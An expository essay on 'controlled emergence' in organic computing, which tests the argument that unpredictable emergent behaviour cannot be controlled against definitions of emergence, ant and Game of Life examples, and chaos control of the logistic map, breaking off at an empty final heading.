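# Whether Emergence Can Be Controlled Without Destroying It

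## Why does controlled emergence look like a contradiction?

Emergence occurs when interactions among a system's many parts produce a pattern or property that no single part has. Flocks of birds and traffic jams are standard examples. A jam can persist after every car originally in it has left and others have taken their place. The English philosopher George Henry Lewes gave the word this meaning in 1875, writing about chemical compounds in which one can no longer see what each ingredient contributed. Since the early 2000s, engineers have tried to use emergence in technical systems, especially in a German research programme called organic computing. They want components to organise themselves while the result stays within limits that people set. They call this controlled emergence, or controlled self-organisation. The phrase sounds contradictory because it seems hard to make a pattern meet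 a specification when nobody specified the pattern.

### Ants on a forked bridge

The usual illustration comes from ants. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes experiments in which a bridge joined a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by two branches, one twice as long as the other. Ants lay trails of pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants. The first ants back at the nest are those that happened to take the short branch both ways, so the short branch gets its marks first. These marks attract more ants, which add their own. In most of 14 experiments the colony settled on the short branch, though no ant had compared the two.

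The result is only statistical, since the colony may stay on the long branch if chance puts the first marks there. In 18 further experiments, the short branch opened 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony kept using the long one, which already carried a trail. Pheromone does evaporate, and *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes how this thins out the roundabout connections in the trail networks between Argentine ants' nests. But Bonabeau and colleagues point out that this species' trails last too long for evaporation to free a colony from a detour it has already marked.

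The micro level is the individual ants, each acting on what it can smell where it stands. The macro level is the colony and its traffic, and the short route exists as a route only at this level. An ant may need to know very little. In the experiments in *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, robots that could only wander at random and avoid obstacles, and could not detect that they had reached a fork, behaved at forks much as Argentine ants do.

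Control is action on a system that aims to bring its behaviour to a goal or keep it within limits. For example, a keeper who wants an ant colony to use the shorter of a bridge's two branches could count the ants on each and wipe the trail off the long branch whenever traffic there grew too heavy. A constraint is a condition that rules out some states or actions and leaves the choice among the rest open. A barrier across the long branch would be a constraint, since it would block that route without directing any ant. It would leave the colony no choice of branch on this bridge but almost every choice on a bridge with two hundred branches, so how much a constraint takes away depends on what else the components could do.

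### Emergence and self-organisation can come apart

Ants on a bridge show both emergence and self-organisation, and many writers treat the two words as synonyms. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) surveyed the literature in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* and concluded that the words name different things. They define emergence as the appearance over time of coherent macro-level properties or patterns that arise from micro-level interactions and are novel, meaning that no individual part carries a representation of the global behaviour. They define self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without outside control, adapting to change as it does so.

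Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. If software agents arrange themselves with no outside help, but each already holds a model of the global behaviour they are to achieve, the group organises itself without producing anything new. The same holds when one agent directs the rest from an explicit plan, even if the group elected that agent itself. De Wolf and Holvoet offer a gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. Its volume results from attraction and repulsion between particles, but the gas is in a stationary state, where the particles change places and the amount of order stays the same. This example is rather weak, because their own definition of emergence requires properties that arise over time. Their better example is a chaotic system, which can keep switching among behaviours that come from the interactions of its parts without ever settling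 into a structure that serves a function.

The distinction between self-organisation and emergence matters for control because an intervention might remove one from a system and leave the other intact. A keeper who steers the ants from outside interferes with self-organisation, while an agent inside the group that knows the plan removes emergence.

### Organic computing and its reasons

Organic computing got its name at a workshop in November 2002, where German computer engineers tried to predict the important technical developments of the next five to ten years. The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, a dissertation written within that programme, counts 18 projects sharing about two million euros a year, on subjects from traffic control to robot coordination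 and chip design. "Organic" means that the systems are life-like, though their hardware is ordinary silicon. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004), in *Organic Computing*, defined an organic computer as a self-organising system that adapts dynamically to the needs of its surroundings, and already warned that the benefits came with potentially serious drawbacks.

Designers wanted such systems because they could no longer keep track of everything in the systems they were building. A car contains numerous processors on a shared network, and Richter cites an estimate that electric and electronic components cause about half of all breakdowns. Nobody can foresee every configuration of a system like that and prescribe the right behaviour for each. Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues (2008), in *Organic Computing*, make the same point about digitally equipped environments in general. If simple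 components can find a workable arrangement by themselves, nobody has to specify it beforehand, and the failure of one component need not bring down the rest. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, summarise the idea as moving decisions from design time to runtime. They also stress that the goal was robustness rather than self-organisation itself. An organic system need not outperform a conventional one as long as it returns more quickly to acceptable performance after a disturbance.

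### From the bottom up and from the top down

Emergence works from the bottom up, while engineering design works from the top down. Christian Müller-Schloer, a computer engineer in Hannover, described this conflict in 2004, and *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, by Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues, restates it for factory robots. A classical developer specifies the whole system, tries to model every state it can enter, and refines the model step by step into executable code. The specification of the whole determines what each part does, whereas in an emergent system the parts determine what the whole does. An exhaustive model of an emergent system is often infeasible and, the paper adds, "even contradictory to the idea of emergence".

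Richter notes that an engineer who starts from the desired global behaviour will struggle to derive local rules that produce it, while one who starts from local rules often cannot predict their combined effect. In the bridge example, the first engineer would have to invent trail-laying. The second would already have trail-laying but would still have to discover that a branch opened half an hour late loses to the one already in use. Giving up one of the two directions would not solve the problem, because developers will go on setting goals and, as Richter remarks, nobody seriously expects a heap of screws, metal parts and electronics to assemble itself into a car.

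Müller-Schloer proposed joining the two directions by adding a layer, the observer/controller. In Richter's account, the components still do the system's productive work according to their local rules. The observer collects raw data from them and condenses it into a few figures that characterise the state of the whole system, sometimes with a forecast. The controller compares these figures with goals that a user or developer has set. As long as the system meets the goals, the controller can leave the components alone. If the system falls short, the controller intervenes, the observer registers the effect, and the controller intervenes again if necessary. Users or developers can thus set goals from above while the system's behaviour still emerges from its components. Richter mentions lifts that fall into step and travel up and down together, an emergent pattern that doesn't help waiting passengers.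 An observer would have to detect the bunching and a controller would have to break it up, with the lifts otherwise left to their own rules.

Two features of this design bear on the dispute. First, the components keep working if the layer stops, though less well, so the layer does not produce the basic behaviour. Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) observe in *Emergent Control* that without the layer the system loses its ability to adapt. Second, the goals may be a range. Hoffmann and colleagues call the set of acceptable states a corridor, and they permit and even want emergent behaviour inside it.

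### What the programme's own researchers said

Researchers in organic computing saw the tension early, though they disagreed about where it lay. A 2006 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, was subtitled "Controlled Emergence". In Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006), its organisers described a "possible contradiction" between free-running processes that generate unexpected results and the engineer's duty to guarantee the desired ones. The participants argued at length about what emergence and self-organisation mean but reached no final definition. The follow-up seminar two years later was subtitled "Controlled Self-organization", as if the two terms were interchangeable.

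Richter writes that combining the two directions of design requires controlled self-organisation, "which might be a contradiction by itself". Dittrich and Kreyssig see a "paradoxical situation" in users wanting to keep control of a system that should organise itself. Würtz (2010), introducing a journal issue on the field, speaks of "conflicting objectives". Tomforde and colleagues, including Müller-Schloer himself thirteen years on, still call the requirement "somewhat contradictory", because people must be able to interfere when self-organisation has unwanted effects.

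These remarks are asides more than arguments. Richter's is in a parenthesis, that of Tomforde and colleagues is between two dashes, and both texts then move on to how to build such systems. Design and emergence run in opposite directions, which is a difficulty, perhaps a severe one, but two lines of work that start from opposite ends can meet. The clashes between unexpected and guaranteed results, and between outside control and a system that organises itself, are more serious, and any real contradiction has to be in one of them.

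### The paradox as an argument

The clash between the unexpected and the guaranteed can be put in three lines:

1. Emergent behaviour is unpredictable.
2. What cannot be predicted cannot be controlled.
3. So controlled behaviour is not emergent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Engineers can't refute it by building a working system as long as both premises stand. If an observer/controller keeps the lifts from bunching, a defender of the argument will answer that the bunching was predictable and so never emergent. The dispute therefore has to be about the premises.

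Some definitions of emergence give Premise 1 some support. Richter quotes a description from the journal *Emergence*, according to which emergent patterns "seem to be unpredictable" and cannot be deduced from the components. He adds that nobody can predict the exact positions of ant trails between nest and food. Yet anyone who has read about the bridge has a fair chance of predicting which branch the colony will use. De Wolf and Holvoet also warn against overstating novelty, because the collective behaviour is implicitly contained in the behaviour of the parts when one studies them in context. The premise therefore depends on whether emergence is unpredictable by definition. The answer may differ between weak emergence, where the outcome follows from the micro rules but can be found only by simulation, and strong emergence, where even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to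 predict the outcome.

Premise 2 is appealing because it seems that one can choose an action for its effect only if one knows what the effect will be. De Wolf and Holvoet may seem to support it when they write that in emergent systems the parts are controllable and the whole is "not directly controllable", but this leaves open the possibility of indirect control. The keeper at the bridge doesn't need to foresee which branch the colony will pick, as long as she can see where the ants are going and wiping the trail works. Whether unpredictability rules out control therefore depends on what control requires. Attempts to hold a system inside a corridor, or to steer a collective through its components' own interactions, test the premise in practice. Groups of AI agents are a harder test, because even a single agent can be hard to predict.

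The worry about the "self" in self-organisation is separate, and it would remain even if both premises were rejected. De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as excluding external control. Data may enter the system from outside but instructions may not, so whether a system is self-organising depends on where one draws its boundary. In their example, a computer organises itself if it configures its own drivers when somebody plugs in a new device, but not if the user has to install them. By this definition, a system is not self-organising when an observer/controller outside its boundary gives it instructions.

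The control layer endangers self-organisation when it sits outside the system boundary, but one can also draw the boundary around it. Tomforde and colleagues do this when they assign the internal part of control to an observer/controller unit within the system. Richter reports a classification that covers such cases: a system is strongly self-organising if it changes its organisation without any explicit central control, and weakly self-organising if the change results from central control or planning inside it. But including the layer endangers emergence as De Wolf and Holvoet define it, because their definition excludes a single part that directs the whole according to an explicit plan.

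The risk of destroying emergence should depend on how much the control layer prescribes. A controller that sets a few limits for the whole system prescribes much less than one that specifies the finished arrangement. Tomforde and colleagues describe degrees of autonomy, ranging from no outside control to complete outside control, and want neither extreme. If they are right, control could gradually reduce the components' freedom, and the point at which it destroys emergence would have to be found case by case. According to the three-line argument, there is no such point, because the first successful act of control already shows that there was no emergence to destroy.

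## Is emergence unpredictable by definition?

Some reference works make Premise 1 of the three-line argument, that emergent behaviour is unpredictable, true by definition. *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, quoted in Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence*, calls a property of a complex system emergent if it arises from the simpler constituents but is "neither predictable from, nor reducible to" their characteristics. Fromm uses a definition without this condition, under which a property of a system is emergent if no fundamental element of the system has it. Because the definitions differ, they don't settle whether emergent behaviour must be unpredictable.

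"Unpredictable" is no clearer than "emergent". It can mean at least four things:

- An outcome is unpredictable in principle if nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and their laws and unlimited computing power.
- It is unpredictable without simulation if it follows from the rules of the parts, but one can find it only by running those rules step by step.
- It is unpredictable to an observer if that person knows the rules and still doesn't see the outcome coming.
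- It is unpredictable in detail if one can say what kind of pattern will form, but not exactly where, when or in what shape.

Something can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not another. At the ants' bridge, the usual outcome no longer surprises anyone who knows the experiments, but nobody can say when the traffic will tip. A definition of emergence may include any one of these kinds of unpredictability, or none, and Premise 1 is a stronger or weaker claim depending on which it includes.

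### Emergence that nobody could deduce

Strong emergence is unpredictable in principle. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the low level. He finds this idea in the British emergentists of the 1920s. One of them, C. D. Broad, argued in 1925 that "trans-ordinal laws" connect the levels of nature. Such a law would be as basic as the laws of physics, and people could learn it only by observing the higher level, because it wouldn't follow from anything at the lower levels.

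Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. But he expects that a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could work out everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

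Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, is more sceptical of a version of strong emergence in which the emergent property acts directly on the parts, over and above whatever the parts do to one another. He grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He adds that its defenders keep citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old when he wrote, and concludes that no active science depends on the idea. The thin literature suggests that scientists don't mean strong emergence when they talk about flocks and ant colonies, though it doesn't refute the metaphysical claim.

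Strong emergence can hardly be what engineers have in mind either. In a computer model of an ant colony, the rules for single ants, the starting positions and the random numbers drawn determine everything that happens. Anyone can reproduce the trails by running the program with the same inputs. The same is true of the software for a bank of lifts, if the inputs include the times at which passengers press the buttons. Consciousness aside, nothing in such a system is strongly emergent, whether or not anybody controls it. A critic who defends Premise 1 by appealing to strong emergence makes the premise true, but can no longer say that control destroys emergence in these systems, because they had none before they were controlled.

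Chalmers describes an intermediate possibility that would trouble engineers more, in which certain high-level configurations have consequences that don't follow from the low-level laws and the starting conditions. A simulation based on the low-level laws would then go wrong whenever such a configuration occurred. He considers this coherent and thinks it is most likely to happen in quantum measurement, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. But he knows of no compelling evidence that it happens anywhere.

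Even strong emergence leaves room for prediction. Chalmers thinks it plausible that brain states determine conscious states by a law of nature, so that duplicating a brain state would duplicate the experience. Someone who had learnt this law from past cases could predict the next one. She could not derive her prediction from the low level alone, but derivation is only one way to know what will happen.

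The description that Richter quotes from the journal *Emergence* is more cautious than the strong definitions it resembles, because it says only that emergent patterns "seem" unpredictable. The journal also lists this apparent unpredictability among several features that make the idea of emergence more important, without saying that every emergent pattern must have them. Another listed feature is that the components can be replaced without disabling the whole, which is true of a traffic jam and has nothing to do with prediction. The passage therefore supports, at most, the claim that emergence is unpredictable to an observer.

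### Emergence that one has to run

Bedau proposed weak emergence as a replacement for the strong kind. His definition applies to a system made of parts. The system's microstates are the states of its parts, and its macrostates are properties built entirely from these, such as the total number of parts in a certain state. A rule called the microdynamic governs how the microstates change from one moment to the next. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters an open system, and the result of each chance event if the rule involves chance. A macrostate is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result.

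His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell stays alive only if two or three are.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a row of three living cells, the middle one has two living neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three living neighbours, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and by the same reasoning the column becomes a row at the next step. Working out these two steps is enough to show that the pattern will alternate between row and column forever.

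The R pentomino has only two more cells and is much harder. Its first steps look like this, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3

. . . .    . . . .    . . # .    . # # .
. . # #    . # # #    . # # .    . # # #
. # # .    . # . .    # . . #    # . . #
. . # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

At step 0 the cell in the centre of the pattern has four living neighbours, so it dies. The dead cells to its upper left and lower left have three living neighbours each, so they come alive. That makes six living cells at step 1. The next three steps have seven, nine and eight, so even the count follows no obvious trend. Bedau reports that after 100 steps the grid holds five stable square blocks, one blinking pattern like the row of three, one travelling pattern called a glider, and some unstable clusters. After 150 steps there are three blocks and two gliders.

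The R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, could grow forever if it kept sending out gliders that nothing stopped. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it does is to let the game run. Anyone with a computer can check that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

Looking up the R pentomino's fate doesn't make it any less weakly emergent, because weak emergence depends on whether the fate can be derived without simulation. Bedau stresses that his definition has nothing to do with anyone's ignorance. Even a being with perfect powers of calculation would have to simulate, though she would do it faster than we can.

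Running a simulation is a way of predicting, because a model that runs faster than the real system gives its user the result beforehand. An engineer who simulates a lift system overnight can know by morning whether its rules will make the lifts bunch when two hundred people arrive within ten minutes. Weak emergence rules out a shortcut from the rules to the outcome, but it doesn't rule out knowing the outcome in advance. For many systems, nobody knows whether such a shortcut exists, a question called computational irreducibility.

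Bedau's definition takes the external conditions as given, including every chance event, but the engineer doesn't know when tomorrow's passengers will arrive, so her prediction depends on a guess about the traffic. This uncertainty doesn't come from emergence, because she would also be unable to predict tomorrow's movements of a single lift that serves calls in the order they arrive, which has no collective behaviour.

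The definition may be too narrow, since it seems to exclude the glider, which Chalmers uses to illustrate weak emergence. A glider consists of five living cells that go through four phases and end up one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who has run four steps can therefore predict, without running the rest, that a glider with nothing in its way will be a million cells further along after four million steps. One solution is to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, depending on how much simulation a derivation takes. A lone glider would then be slightly emergent and the R pentomino much more so.

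Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the definition is too wide. To be emergent, a macrostate must be algorithmically compressible as well as impossible to derive without simulation, which means that a description shorter than a full listing can capture it. Working out the state of a grid of cells that flickers without any order might well take a simulation, but there would be no pattern to call emergent. This amendment counts against Premise 1. If an emergent macrostate must have a short description, then emergence requires some regularity at the macro level, and people use regularities to make predictions. A person who knew nothing of Conway's rule could learn the glider's diagonal course by watching it.

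It is less certain that Bedau's definition is as independent of observers as he claims. It distinguishes simulations from derivations that take shortcuts, and if we can draw that distinction only by referring to what some reasoner can do, the definition still depends on an observer. But that reasoner would be idealised, and she would still need a simulation even if she had seen the pattern before.

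### Emergence that surprises someone

Another definition makes the observer's reaction part of emergence on purpose. Researchers in artificial life build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemicals, and in the 1990s they were calling a great many striking results emergent. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complain that the label often took the place of an explanation. They saw no prospect of an agreed definition, so they proposed a test on the model of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

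1. Design: a designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. Observation: an observer who knows the design completely describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

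One system that passes is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant eventually builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. L1 describes single moves and L2 describes highways, and an observer who knows both rules still wonders where the highway comes from.

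One robot that fails the test has two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together make it follow walls. Its builder, Luc Steels, had called the wall-following emergent because the robot doesn't sense whether it is keeping a constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out that the robot will follow walls.

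Their most revealing case is a flock of simulated birds that steer by three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their average heading, and move towards their average position. The flock parts at an obstacle and comes together again behind it. When Craig Reynolds published this model in 1987, it was a clear case of emergence. By the time of the test, widespread use in computer graphics had made it so familiar that, Ronald and colleagues write, one could now decline to call it emergent. By this definition, a system stops being emergent once it no longer surprises people. They accept this consequence, but because people are easily surprised, they also consider how hard it is to bridge the gap between the two languages and how long the surprise lasts.

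Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, reject surprise as a criterion. They object that if surprise were necessary, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and not even then if they had been warned. A scientific property can't depend on the observer's ignorance. They keep the idea of two languages but replace surprise with novelty, meaning that the high-level language must contain concepts that the low-level language lacks. "Glider" is such a concept because Conway's rule mentions only cells and neighbours, and it remains one however many gliders a person has seen. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, also thinks that a definition of emergence probably doesn't need observers or surprise, and he would drop novelty as well.

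The objection is convincing if emergence is meant to be a property of systems. Ronald and colleagues had a more modest aim, a seal of approval for use within one field, and for that purpose a verdict that changes with what people know may be tolerable. But it doesn't help resolve the paradox. Suppose an engineer studies a group of bunching lifts until she can foresee the bunching and prevent it. By the surprise test, the bunching is no longer emergent for her, though it can still surprise a colleague who is new to the building. Her understanding removed the emergence, not her control, because the same thing would have happened if she had only studied the lifts.

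Ronald and Sipper, who helped devise the test, later discussed engineering in *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), where they compare two imagined robots. One is a mail cart that follows painted lines, and nobody wants surprises from it. The other collects rubbish in an office at night, using a control program produced by artificial evolution. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the litter. Its engineer can't explain this figure in terms of sensors and control algorithms, and it amazes her each time she thinks about it, even when the robot is "working as designed". Ronald and Sipper call this unsurprising surprise, meaning that the gap in understanding remains but the engineer has come to expect a surprise within known bounds.

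If the robot keeps collecting about 72% of the litter, its engineer can predict how well it will do without being able to derive the result from its parts. The behaviour of the whole can therefore be predictable even when surprise is part of the definition of emergence and the surprise lasts. The prediction depends on testing, and Ronald and Sipper demand very rigorous testing because no theory can be used to work out where the robot's reliability ends. They mention handwriting recognisers that developed unexpected weaknesses after going on sale.

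Chalmers also includes the observer in his account of emergence. He uses Bedau's term, "weakly emergent", for a phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles, and in a 1990 note attached to the paper he calls emergence "a psychological property". Fromm treats Bedau's and Chalmers's uses of the term as the same, but a case can fit one and not the other. The fate of the R pentomino is no longer unexpected to an enthusiast who knows its history by heart, but deriving it still takes a simulation.

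Chalmers's note includes an everyday example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating system becomes overloaded when about 35 users are logged in. Nobody wrote the number 35 into the software; it results from the way the programs share the machine. The first overload may well have puzzled the administrator, but by the third she could have predicted the next one to within a few users, even though she still couldn't have derived the number from the code.

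### Kinds of emergence that one can predict

Fromm's classification includes emergence that is predictable from the start. He sorts cases by the feedback between the whole and its parts, and assigns each type a degree of predictability.

| Type | Feedback | Examples | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: nominal or intentional | None from the whole to the parts | The function of a clock, the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
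| II: weak | From the whole back to the parts | Foraging ants, flocks, market prices, fads | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
| III: multiple | Several loops, some amplifying and some damping | Stripes on animal coats, stock markets, patterns in the Game of Life | Not predictable, or chaotic |
| IV: strong | All of these, and loops between different evolutionary systems | A new evolutionary system with a code of its own | Not predictable in principle |

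Type I would refute Premise 1 if it counted as emergence. The parts of a clock have fixed roles, its maker intends the result, and no single gear tells the time. A defender of the premise will answer that this is emergence in name only, and that objection has some merit. Chalmers points out that if emergence required only a property that no part has, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. Fromm says that some of his Type I cases can barely be called emergence.

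Type II is better evidence, because it includes ants and flocks, and nobody in the dispute wants to deny that these are emergent. A foraging colony makes trails, and the trails direct the ants, so the whole and its parts influence each other. Fromm says one can predict such systems in principle, but not in every detail. In *Ten Questions* he explains that one can say roughly which emergent phenomena will appear in a system of many agents, but not exactly when. His unstable Type II cases are also only partly predictable. When everyone wants whatever product everyone else has, it is easy to foresee that one product will win but hard to say which, because small accidents at the start can decide the outcome, as happened with video cassettes and keyboard layouts.

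The predictability column is the weakest part of the scheme. Fromm puts every pattern in the Game of Life, including gliders, under Type III, which he describes as unpredictable or chaotic, although a lone glider's path is easy to forecast. He also equates Type II with Bedau's weak emergence, whose main example is the Game of Life. Feedback and predictability evidently don't vary together as neatly as the table suggests. The scheme is a reminder that emergent systems differ widely in how predictable they are, but one can't use it to determine how predictable a given system is.

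Stepney and colleagues offer cases in which designers relied on an emergent property. In Mondex, a scheme for electronic money, each purse is a chip that sends and receives messages and adjusts its own balance. A transfer between purses is a single, indivisible event only at the level of the whole exchange. They count this as a weakly emergent property of the message rules. Computer memory is another example, since it arises from logic gates connected in feedback loops, though no single gate stores anything. A sceptic may find these cases as trivial as the clock. Stepney and colleagues would answer that emergence comes in strengths, depending on how far apart the two languages are. They see no reason to conclude that emergent properties must be unpredictable and therefore impossible to design.

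### A definition that engineers can use

Researchers in organic computing have complained that the philosophical terms hardly apply to intelligent technical systems. Strong emergence, if it exists at all, doesn't occur in a lift system, and weak emergence occurs nearly everywhere; Bedau himself calls it rampant in complex systems. An engineer can't use either term to determine whether the lifts show more emergence this morning than they did last night, or whether a change to the rules will increase it. An observer/controller needs this information while the system is running. These researchers therefore want a new definition that would let them measure emergence, and then control and even design it.

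According to Richter, early writers such as John Stuart Mill and George Henry Lewes treated the emergent process as a black box, where one can see the inputs and outputs but not how one becomes the other. More recent authors, including Fromm, look for the origin of the process in the system's dynamics and try to reproduce it. Even so, Richter found few research fields that used emergence in a systematic, quantitative way. One approach in organic computing is to treat emergence as an increase in order, measured by a fall in entropy, which is high when a system is disordered. Stepney and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the high-level and low-level languages instead.

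A natural objection is that this changes the subject. The engineers answer the critic with a different concept of emergence, one that doesn't involve unpredictability, and claim they can control that. If emergence simply means a gain in order, then a sergeant produces a great deal of it by lining up a hundred recruits, and nobody doubted that this kind of order could be controlled.

The example of the recruits shows that a measure of order isn't a definition of emergence. But after measuring the order, an engineer can test whether it is emergent by adding De Wolf and Holvoet's condition that it must arise from interactions among components, none of which carries a plan of the whole. The recruits' line fails this condition because the sergeant has the plan and gives the orders, while a queue that forms by itself at a bus stop may meet it. Applying the condition takes more effort than measuring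 the order, since the engineer must examine how the components work, but it answers the objection.

A critic's definition of emergence should also cover the cases that made the term useful, such as colonies, flocks and traffic jams. Requiring unpredictability in principle would exclude all of them, and requiring surprise would exclude each one once people learned how it works. A definition by origin and level includes them, so it has the better claim to describe what engineers hoped to use and critics said the engineers would lose.

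### What is left of the premise

Emergence is unpredictable by definition only if one chooses a definition that makes it so. Premise 1 can still be true in a particular sense of "unpredictable", but the argument is valid only if Premise 2 uses the word in the same sense. A critic can't use the R pentomino to establish Premise 1 and then defend Premise 2 by saying that nobody can control what is unknowable in principle.

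If the critic means strong emergence, Premise 2 may well be plausible, but the argument no longer applies to ants or lifts. If the critic means surprise, Premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody can control what still puzzles them. The administrator who limits logins to 30 without knowing why the machine fails at 35 is a counterexample.

The two remaining senses are more serious because they fit real collectives and still apply once the system is familiar. Many emergent outcomes seem impossible to predict without simulation, and many are predictable in kind but not in detail. To use either sense in the argument, a critic has to show that control requires predicting the outcome without simulating it, or predicting its details.

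## Does unpredictability rule out control?

Premise 2 of the three-line argument, that what cannot be predicted cannot be controlled, is a claim about all systems, so one clear counterexample would refute it, even one that isn't emergent. A well-known equation from population biology is such a counterexample. Nobody can forecast its long-run behaviour in detail, but anyone who can adjust one number in it can keep it within limits or hold it steady.

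### A population that nobody can forecast

The equation is the logistic map:

x' = r x(1 − x)

Suppose that x is the number of beetles in a cage, as a share of the most the cage can hold, and that x' is the share one generation later. Then x' = rx(1 − x), where the growth rate r depends on how well the breeder feeds the beetles. A small population multiplies by almost r. A crowded one runs out of food and crashes, because 1 − x is close to zero.

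At r = 3.9 the population never settles down, and two cages that start almost alike soon have little in common:

| Generation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage A | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.543 | 0.604 |
| Cage B | 0.401 | 0.550 | 0.444 | 0.374 |

A small difference between the populations of two cages grows, on average, by a factor of about 1.6 per generation, so counting the beetles a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about thirty generations. Mathematicians call this behavior chaotic. The rule involves no chance, but the population is still unpredictable in detail because nobody knows the starting value exactly.

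### Keeping the population in a band

The population's upper and lower limits are easy to calculate. The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so no generation can exceed 3.9/4 = 0.975. The worst crash follows that maximum and takes the population down to 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.095.

A population inside this band cannot leave it. The graph of the map has a single hump, so the lowest result must come from one end of the band. The upper end leads to 0.095 and the lower end to 0.336, and both are inside. A population that starts below the band more than triples every generation until it enters, and one that starts above the band falls below it and then climbs in. The only exceptions are an empty cage and a completely full one.

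The breeder can also move the band by changing r, since the top is r/4 and the top determines the bottom. If she lowers r to 3.8, the population stays between about 0.18 and 0.95. This nearly doubles its guaranteed minimum, and its motion is still chaotic. But at r = 3.83, between the old setting and the new one, the population falls into a regular three-generation cycle. Whether a bound preserves irregular motion therefore depends on how it is imposed.

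A defender of Premise 2 can reply that the breeder controls only what she can predict. She can foresee that the population will stay in the band, but she can't foresee or control where in the band it will be. That is correct, but it doesn't save the three-line argument. If emergent behaviour is unpredictable only in its details, a designer can set limits on it without predicting them, and Premise 2 gives no reason to think otherwise.

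### Holding the population at one value

The breeder can even control what nobody could forecast. The population stays constant if x' = x. Setting x = r x(1 − x) and dividing by x gives 1 = r(1 − x), so x = 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.744 at r = 3.9. Left alone, the population doesn't stay at this fixed point. The slope of the map there is r(1 − 2x) = 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign and nearly doubles with each generation.

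Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system at such a point by making small adjustments. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, work through the method for the logistic map at r = 3.8, and the same steps apply at 3.9. Let d be this generation's deviation from the fixed point, and let Δr be the breeder's change to the growth rate. If both are small, the next generation's deviation is approximately

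d' = −1.9 d + 0.19 Δr

The 0.19 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point, which is how strongly x' responds to a change in r. To make d' zero, the breeder sets Δr = (1.9/0.19) d, or about ten times the deviation.

Suppose the population is 0.005 above the fixed point. If the breeder does nothing, it will be 0.0096 below a generation later. If the breeder raises r by 0.05 for that one generation, it will be only 0.0002 below. After one more correction, the deviation will be at most a few millionths.

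The approximation fails far from the fixed point. If the population were 0.3 below it, the rule would require lowering r by 3. The breeder therefore limits the change in r to, say, 0.05 and does nothing until the population comes within 0.005 of the fixed point. This will happen because a chaotic trajectory eventually passes close to every point of the region in which it moves. If the population visited all parts of the band equally often, about one generation in ninety would fall within this window. Boccaletti and colleagues calculate that halving the limit doubles the average wait.

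This kind of control ends the irregular motion, since the population stays constant for as long as the breeder keeps correcting it. It also lets anyone predict the population 200 generations ahead, which nobody could do before she began. Premise 2 treats prediction as a precondition of control, but here prediction is a result of control. If she stops correcting when the deviation is 0.0001, the deviation will reach 0.1 after about eleven generations and the chaos will return.

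The sensitivity that makes forecasts fail also lets small adjustments control the system. As Ott and colleagues point out, a small adjustment to a system that isn't chaotic changes its behaviour only slightly. At r = 2.9 the beetles settle at 0.655 on their own, and raising r by 0.05 moves them to 0.661. At r = 3.9 a breeder who can change r by no more than 0.05 can choose among many regular patterns that already exist in the chaos but are unstable. She could hold the population at 0.744, or make it alternate between 0.359 and 0.897.

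### How much the controller has to predict

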